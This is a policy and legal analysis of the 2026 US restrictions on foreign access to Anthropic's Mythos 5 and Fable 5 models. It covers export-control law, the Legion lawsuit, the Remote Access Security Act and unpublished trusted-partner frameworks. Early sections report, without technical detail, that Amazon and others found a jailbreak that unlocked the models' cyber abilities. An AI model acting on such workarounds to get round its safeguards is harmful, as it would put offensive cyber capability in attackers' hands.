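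Those are an interested party's tests, but some people on the other side of the dispute agreed with the main point. Several US officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. (She had her copy from Anthropic.)

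It is harder to judge whether the jailbreak could have gone further. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Amazon would not discuss the matter, and officials offered no public evidence. When Axios asked why the order singled out Anthropic, an official replied that other companies' models fell below the bar that Mythos had set. That would justify recalling Anthropic's model while leaving GPT-5.5 on sale if the jailbreak gave the public something close to Mythos 5, but not if it gave them only what GPT-5.5 already did.

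The dispute over whether Amodei "refused" is partly about wording. Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down and that it did not. Politico's sources in the administration said that Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment, which an official in a hurry might well call a refusal. Sacks was repeating what others had told him. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat and about when the talks began. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company, while Anthropic's side says the first call came at about 1 p.m.

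The news site Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from China. Such a suspicion would fit Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence better than a list of minor flaws does, but the only public evidence for it is one anonymous remark.

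### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American business had received before. Anthropic challenged this in court. By mid-June, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) observed, one department considered Anthropic's models too dangerous for foreigners to use, while another thought the government itself shouldn't use them because the company was too dangerous.

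The day after the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out, which encouraged the view that the letter was revenge. Sacks insisted that the two disputes were unconnected.

The people who drove the June decision were not the ones who had fallen out with Anthropic. Bessent had earlier helped the White House re-engage with the company, and intelligence officials were pressing ahead with a classified contract for the National Security Agency to use its technology. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but the government made that request before launch, whereas it threatened Anthropic with prosecution after a launch. The old quarrel probably made officials quicker to assume bad faith, even if it did not cause the order.

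### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Wednesday Trump and Amodei were in the same room at the G7 summit in France, where allies were asking for a say in who gets such models. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The US official who spoke to Axios said that the National Security Agency and CAISI, the government's testing centre, found Anthropic's changes inadequate and asked for more.

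The eventual fix was a new classifier. Anthropic reported that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to be offline for so long. CAISI's own findings might explain this, but the public has only the two sides' descriptions of them.

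On 26 June, Lutnick sent another letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, and to their foreign employees. Anthropic could also restore access for its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them government agencies. A Canadian engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but a Canadian bank still could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

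Fable 5, the version with cyber safeguards, stayed restricted for four more days. The version without them returned first, even though the reported fault was in Fable 5. That order makes sense only if officials were mainly concerned with who the users were, since they could check a hundred institutions on a list but not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July in Anthropic's own products, with a temporary cap on how much subscribers could use it. Anthropic promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on one of Amazon's services the same day.

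### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The company would look for security risks in the models and deal with them, tell the government about any malicious activity, and work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". Lutnick added that he could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

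The third undertaking is the broadest, because it extends to models that did not yet exist. Anthropic's own account gives it some content:

- When a new model significantly advances the frontier in an area that matters for national security, designated government partners will get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
- Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
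- It will set aside computing power and dedicated teams for joint research with the government.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this formalised what Anthropic had been doing for nearly two years. The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure, among other things, how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on that point on 12 June, they would have had much less to argue about.

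### Foreign organisations and Mythos 5

Foreign users regained Fable 5 on the same day as Americans, but they did not regain Mythos 5 on the same terms. From 30 June nobody needed a licence to export either model, so the export rules no longer prevented Anthropic from reconnecting its approved partners in Europe or Asia. Anthropic instead announced that it had restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" and was coordinating with the government over the remaining partners, domestic and international. It gave no date or criteria. Chatham House presumed on 2 July that the European Union would regain its access, but on 3 July Axios still considered it uncertain when and how allied countries would get Anthropic's models.

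The wait after 30 June was therefore the result of an understanding between Anthropic and the US government. A foreign bank could have read an export rule and applied for a licence under it, but this arrangement had no application process, so the bank had to wait for Anthropic to contact it.

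## Is letting a foreigner use a model an export?

Letting a foreigner use a model is probably not an export if the foreigner only types questions and reads the answers, though giving a foreign employee the model's weights probably is. In its June letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated both as exports, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it could.

### The Act, the regulations and the letter

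The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch power to control exports of sensitive dual-use items. Under the Act, BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which define terms such as "export" and "release". These regulations are also the legal basis for is-informed letters.

BIS normally uses these letters narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS typically tells a maker of chips or chipmaking equipment that it needs a licence to supply particular customers who may be involved in weapons work. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025. A letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new regulation. The June letter was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign person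 in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines in detail. One was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela but not Canada. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or why a rule about a few hostile countries justified a ban on all foreigners. The government would probably cite the risk of diversion, since someone working for Chinese intelligence could open an account in Toronto. That worry is reasonable, but it would also justify a worldwide ban on almost anything useful that a company sells online.

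The other provision was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of the 2018 Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. It suits a powerful new model better, since it isn't confined to hostile countries. But Congress did not specify in either provision that using a model counts as exporting it, and the government can require a license only for an export or one of the related transfers that the Act covers.

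### A Canadian engineer in Toronto and Boston

Suppose the June letter is in force and a Canadian engineer in Toronto wants to use Fable 5. Her request travels to a server in the United States. The model runs there, and the text of its answer comes back to her.

An export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the United States. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the letter used similar words and added "in any manner". The engineer's lawyer would reply that the model never left the United States. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said its authority does not extend to cloud services. A company that rents out time on a computer in Virginia has not exported the computer, and by the same reasoning Anthropic has not exported Fable 5.

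The government could respond that those opinions dealt with ordinary computing and that BIS can revise its views. It could also point out that the engineer gets almost all of the model's value. But people who rent a powerful computer get most of its value too, and BIS did not call that an export. The answer would be different if a provider ran the model in a Canadian data centre, because the provider would have exported the weights by moving them across the border before the engineer logged in.

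If a foreigner uses the model from a hotel in Boston, nothing leaves the country. The Commerce Department would then have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a release of technology or source code.

Commerce would therefore have to show that using Fable 5 "releases" it. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a quick look at an item does not automatically count as a release, and neither does merely being able to access the technology, since nothing has yet been revealed. The engineer sees the model's answers but not its weights, source code or design. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, and concludes that if it is not one, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States.

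The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation of a model on the model's answers. If the imitation is good, those answers do reveal something of the technology. But the regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code, which is close to unreadable. A skilled person can reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If an American company can give a Canadian visitor a program she might reverse-engineer, it is hard to see why letting her question a model should count as a release.

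That comparison is convincing for an engineer debugging her own software, but less so for a customer who sends millions of queries to copy the model, because that customer is extracting something. Lutnick's letter applied to both kinds of user.

Her employer might have a problem too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses to check for models built into other software. A sales tool or coding program may pass a request to a restricted model without the user knowing. If the user is a foreign employee, the company that runs the tool could face a deemed-export question.

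### A Canadian who can read the weights

The government's case is much stronger if the Canadian works for Anthropic and can open the file of weights. If she copies it to a computer in Toronto, that is an ordinary export. If she opens it in the company's American offices, she is viewing the technology itself. According to the Harvard Law Review, that is probably a release and therefore a deemed export to Canada.

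Her lawyer could still argue that weights are rather like object code, because they are billions of numbers that a machine runs and a person can't usefully read. If a court classed them as object code, the deemed-export rule would not apply to her in the American office, though sending the file to Toronto would still be an export. The Biden administration's 2025 control on weights treated them as technology, but the Trump administration never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026.

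There are also practical reasons not to restrict foreign staff. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026) that its officials had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because they worried about the effect on business in the United States. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign researchers from a model could exclude some of the people best able to fix its safeguards.

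### What exactly did the letter control?

Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" without specifying which part of them it covered. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein suggested that the government might be controlling the weights, dangerous outputs, or any use of the running model.

Control of the weights has the best legal basis but would have done little. It would have affected some of Anthropic's staff but not the engineer in Toronto, so it can't explain an order that officials expected to take both models offline.

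Controls on dangerous outputs could apply to her. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and those items arguably include some tools for cyber attacks. If she asks for a working attack program and gets one, Anthropic has arguably sent controlled technology to Canada. The release is clear because she has the text. If she asks for help with a spreadsheet, the answer contains no controlled technology.

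To justify a blanket ban on that basis, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers, so only a complete cutoff was safe. The legal question would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which Anthropic and the White House were already disputing. Another problem is that Lutnick's letter did not mention outputs or name any controlled item they might help someone build. And an answer the model has not yet written is at most something a user could potentially obtain, which BIS has said is not a release.

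The reading that any use is controlled is the one that matches what happened. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the order stretched laws about transferring sensitive technology to cover merely using it. Anthropic evidently read the letter that way too, since it switched off ordinary access, but a company facing criminal penalties tends to take the cautious reading whether or not it is correct. On this reading, the government has to overcome both the cloud opinions and the 2016 explanation of "release".

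The government's case also has to contend with an exemption for published software. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes software that has been widely disseminated, which according to Harvard Law Review gave Anthropic a plausible defence. The government could answer that the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy, and that only approved organisations could use Mythos 5 at all. That is a good answer to the exemption, but it creates a problem for the rest of the government's case. If using Fable 5 doesn't give the model to the public, it is difficult to see how it gives the model to an engineer in Toronto.

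Commerce might have had a stronger case if it had first added the models to its public list of controlled items, with technical thresholds that other developers could read. A listing would have settled which item the government was controlling, but not whether using that item over the internet counts as exporting it.

### Why sanctions law fits no better

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is broader in some ways. It covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, so the government would not need to prove that a model had been transferred. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services.

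But the Berman Amendment bars the use of this statute to control "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. The president also needs a declared national emergency. The one in Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology, might serve. But that order was designed for imports, and it requires officials to determine which countries or people are adversaries, which would be hard to do for Canada. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

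Commerce could point to the sanctions rules and argue that if OFAC can restrict a cloud service, BIS can too. The Harvard Law Review doubts this would work, because the two agencies get their powers from differently worded statutes.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress had noticed the gap before Anthropic's models made it urgent, because Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips can rent them through the cloud. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports, and issue licences and penalties for it. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that BIS would first need a finding that the use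 of the item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The Senate has its own version, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in December 2025. The differences matter a good deal to allies:

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Appears to include finished software used online, and so hosted models | Rented computing infrastructure only |
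| Whose access | Not limited to the Senate bill's short list of countries | People and entities tied to China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Progress | Passed in January 2026 | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee |

The Senate bill would not cover the engineer in Toronto, both because she is Canadian and because she is using a finished model. The House bill would give Commerce a much better legal basis for another order like the one in June. IAPS wants the Senate to cover managed services on which customers train or run models. It also argues that Congress should specify what BIS may and may not control if it includes finished software.

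The bill's supporters have unintentionally helped the case against the June letter. Its Senate sponsors argued that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). If BIS already had the power, Congress would have less need to grant it. The government can fairly reply that legislators often pass bills to clear up a doubt, and that a bill that hasn't become law proves little about an earlier law.

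The bill has still not become law. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, urged its passage in late June, and the Senate does not appear to have acted since. Meanwhile BIS has used its existing powers to tackle the chip problem. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule controls the supply of physical chips, where BIS's authority is clearer, and does not settle whether a foreigner who uses a model has received an export.

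### Who has to agree before a letter goes out?

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and that the law did not require a review, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters.

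As a result, the Commerce Department could cut off every bank in Canada on its own, even though an application from Anthropic for a licence to supply just one of them would have let officials from several departments weigh in, including the diplomats responsible for relations with Canada. Kessler's position may also have a weakness. In the same section of the 2018 Act that Lutnick cited, Congress set up an interagency process to identify the emerging technologies that need controls, and a challenger could question whether that process had ever identified Anthropic's models.

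Kessler also denied that the letter had been "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

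### The Legion lawsuit

The engineer in Toronto has real counterparts at Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June and called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That seems overstated for a model that had been on sale for three days, but Legion argued that it could never recover the lost ground in such a fast-moving market.

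The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to throw out the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and that equating access with release had no proper basis in the statute or the regulations. It also raised the "informational materials" argument.

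A challenger has reason to frame the case around the limits of the government's power, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency for acting arbitrarily. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials clearly exceeded what the 2018 Act allows, and these are hard to win.

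Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and no ruling has come to light since. The government could argue that the case is moot, because there is no longer an order to overturn. Legion's best response would be that a defendant can't always end a lawsuit by stopping the conduct at issue, and that Lutnick has reserved the right to bring the controls back. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the legal question will stay open, and another letter could raise it again.

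### What can an ally claim?

BIS sends an is-informed letter confidentially to the American exporter and has no evident duty to warn the foreign customers or governments the letter affects. Congress did state in the 2018 Act that export controls work best when several countries adopt them together, but that is a statement of policy and does not entitle the Canadian or Australian government to be consulted.

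Appeals are not much more promising. BIS's regulations let people appeal some decisions that directly harm them, but the appeal goes to the under secretary, in this case Kessler. It is unclear whether a foreign customer could appeal a letter addressed to someone else. Foreign companies can also sue in American courts, but on the same narrow grounds as Legion. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker that argued BIS had no power to put it on an export blacklist.

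Trade agreements leave a similar gap. Canada's agreement with the United States and Mexico lets each government take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security. If Canada complained about a model ban, the United States could invoke that exception.

In practice, a foreign user depends on an American company being willing to sue. Anthropic was the obvious candidate in June, but it negotiated instead. Legion had a grievance because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans and so cut off both. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with this kind of order. If Anthropic can sort its users that way, another ban could leave Americans connected, and far fewer companies in the United States would have a reason to sue.

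## Who now decides which foreign users get the newest models?

American developers still draw up the lists of organisations that get their newest models early. Since June 2026 the US government has also had a say in them, but it has not published the rules it uses. A foreign company can usually buy a model once it is on general sale. Before that, officials in Washington can delay the company's access without banning anything, and can also deny it versions with fewer cyber safeguards.

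### What the June executive order set up

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June called for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before other trusted partners get a model. The text in the Federal Register lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities cross the threshold for review. The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

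The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold after consulting other officials. Because the tests behind it are classified, a developer can't tell on its own whether its model is covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins told developers to expect that they would have to ask. It also pointed out that the order doesn't define "trusted partners".

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the public usually gets it later. Another law firm's briefing, Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, therefore warns that the whole wait can be longer than 30 days. A foreign company that isn't a partner waits through both stages. The original proposal was for 90 days of government review.

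Officials and developers are supposed to choose partners in order to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that should get help obtaining cyber tools, including covered models. It does not mention allies. Officials could still approve a Canadian power company, but they have no instruction to consider one, even though the Canadian and American grids are connected.

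The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use the order as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, but they keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on one of those laws against Anthropic. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company left off a partner list can't sue under it.

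The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government began choosing users before the framework existed. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been briefing officials on the model for about a month. It knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

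The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Executives told WIRED that OpenAI sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but they could not give details of how the White House was deciding (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

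All the first partners were based in the United States, but their overseas employees could use the model too, according to eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), a reprint from the news agency AFP. A Canadian engineer in an approved American bank's Toronto office could therefore use GPT-5.6, while one at a Canadian bank could not. Lutnick's letter of the same day similarly allowed foreign employees of listed American institutions to use Mythos 5 again. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had tried to exclude every foreigner. Access now depended on the employer's nationality, which is much easier to check than each user's.

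OpenAI planned to add some international partners the following week. By 8 July it was expanding the preview globally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. It released the model to everyone on 9 July. The preview lasted thirteen days, and the phase limited to American organisations was somewhat shorter.

That is a small delay for most businesses, and most American companies had to wait too. It matters more to a security team, which may have only a few months before attackers get similar tools. OpenAI objected on those grounds and said that such a government process should not become the long-term default. It also argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but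 did not produce a complete, working attack on its own.

During the preview, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source then told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a general launch. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

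### Glasswing, Daybreak and Gold Eagle

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a standing programme for organisations that defend important systems. Anthropic's is Project Glasswing, whose members can use Mythos. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was widening access. It planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Members included health, communications, power and water organisations, which used the model to scan their own systems for flaws.

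It is unclear how many of the 150 are foreign or how many have had their access restored since the ban. Anthropic's figures also don't quite match the officials' account, in which the company added about 50 organisations to a list of 111.

OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak, a consortium for its own cyber models. OpenAI also sorts defenders into three tiers, according to Claw Times, a small news site. The first gets the ordinary GPT-5.5. The second, for users whose defensive work OpenAI has verified, gets a version with more precise safeguards. The third gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which helps with tasks the ordinary model refuses, such as testing whether an attack on the user's own network would work. Foreign bodies can get into the top tier. In early July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still negotiating for access to Mythos.

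The third programme, Gold Eagle, is a government clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, checks them, and decides which ones need fixing first. When many organisations scan the same code with powerful models, they can find flaws faster than anyone can fix them, and two teams may waste time on the same bug. The July announcement by the White House (2026) describes work with American infrastructure companies and open-source software projects, but does not mention foreign members or any power to decide who may use a model.

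CNBC reported on 17 July that the administration had taken such a power anyway. Two people familiar with the matter said the government was now dictating which companies and entities could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One of them linked this to Gold Eagle. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the claim, the programme would create a central body to decide which partners could join a rollout, and a developer would need its agreement before adding any.

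The CNBC report is plausible but thinly sourced, especially on Gold Eagle's role. The executive order puts the clearinghouse in a section on defending American systems and the choice of trusted partners in a section on releasing models. One office could still do both jobs, since the organisations best placed to fix flaws are natural candidates for early access. Officials had already approved Anthropic's list of 111 before the June dispute, so CNBC oversimplified when it wrote that companies had chosen the users "until now".

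The public record on each arrangement looks like this:

| | Who proposes users | Who approves them | Foreign organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI | US officials | None at first, then a global expansion by 8 July |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Anthropic at first, with government approval of a list of 111; government approval for new partners since July, according to CNBC's sources | Spread over more than 15 countries, with no clear count |
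| Daybreak | OpenAI | OpenAI at first; the government since July, according to CNBC's sources | No public count found |
| Gold Eagle | Unclear | Unclear | The announcement mentions only American companies |

The companies describe in general terms the kind of defender they want, but the government does not appear to have published criteria for accepting or rejecting the names they send. A Danish hospital group that wants Mythos can therefore make its case to Anthropic, but it cannot know what an American official will look for or whether one has already turned it down.

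### "Trusted partners" after Évian

Allied leaders tried to get a more dependable arrangement while the ban on Anthropic's models was still in force. At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Évian on Monday 15 June, several countries' representatives discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters the next day that the idea was to let selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the restrictions on foreigners (*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

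If Washington approved France as a partner, the French government could presumably decide which of its hospitals and banks needed a model. If Washington approved companies one at a time, it would have to vet each French bank, and the French government would have little influence over the result. Glasswing already worked much like the second option.

The summit produced no agreement. RUSI describes the leaders' session with the AI companies as inconclusive and reports that it did not deal with the order against Anthropic. A White House official told Reuters only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies".

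In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a future technology dialogue, which was expected to include frontier models. The United Arab Emirates also wanted a say in the decisions. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Axios noted that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access whenever it chose.

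By August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the executive order, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AISI could test them.

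### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it.

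Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, called the decision "baffling" and said "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, which companies were involved or who the trusted partners were.

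The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. If it published them, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and rival states would learn which kinds of attack worry American agencies most. Those risks don't explain why the procedure for becoming a trusted partner also has to be secret. Officials could publish an application form, the requirements and a way to appeal without revealing any test questions.

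In early September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

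American companies were confused too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme in September as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but people outside the administration did not know how the programme worked. A hospital in Denmark would have had even less chance of finding out how to join than a large American company with lobbyists in Washington.

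The White House does not appear to have published the framework, a list of partners or an agreement with allies since then. Officials may have settled more in private, and approved foreign organisations may have no reason to announce their approval.

### How voluntary is it?

The White House is right about the text of its order. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* found no government veto over launches and concluded that participating developers keep control of the timing. WilmerHale also expected the voluntary terms to become part of government contracts and purchasing standards over time. The federal government is a large customer for many of these developers, so a company that refused the terms might lose government business even though it had broken no rule.

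OpenAI had a more immediate reason to cooperate with even a polite request from the White House, because it had just seen what happened after Anthropic left its models up despite an informal request.

Critics from different political camps call the result licensing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, described "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "informal" licensing without consistent rules, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank firmly opposed to the administration, agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It warns of a hypothetical case in which a president secretly gives one political party early access and refuses it to the other. It accepts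 that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and judicial review.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of approval. The White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, while CNBC's sources described the approval of users. A developer could be free to launch a model whenever it likes and still need agreement on who gets the early or less restricted version, which is the decision that matters to a foreign bank that wants Mythos. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* goes further and concludes that the government has gained practical control over the distribution of frontier AI. That seems too strong for models on general sale, since GPT-5.6 reached foreign and American customers on the same day.

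The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a case in which a developer gave a model to a partner despite officials' objections and faced no consequences. No such case seems to have become public. OpenAI accepted an approval process it openly disliked for the GPT-5.6 preview, which suggests the scheme is not voluntary.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act, a published law, gives the EU's AI Office its powers to examine frontier models. Article 91 lets the office request information and documents, and Article 92 lets it evaluate models and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

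The published rules are still vague in places. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term. It also notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. An American agency that can offer developers contracts and early warning of threats may get more cooperation, even without a statute.

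The EU's powers let the AI Office inspect a model, but they don't entitle a European hospital to use it. They are also of little help if an American developer never offers the model in Europe. When Regnier said in early July that the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic, the Commission's enforcement powers were a month from taking effect, and it was asking to join Glasswing like any other applicant.

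## Does belonging to the Five Eyes still secure access?

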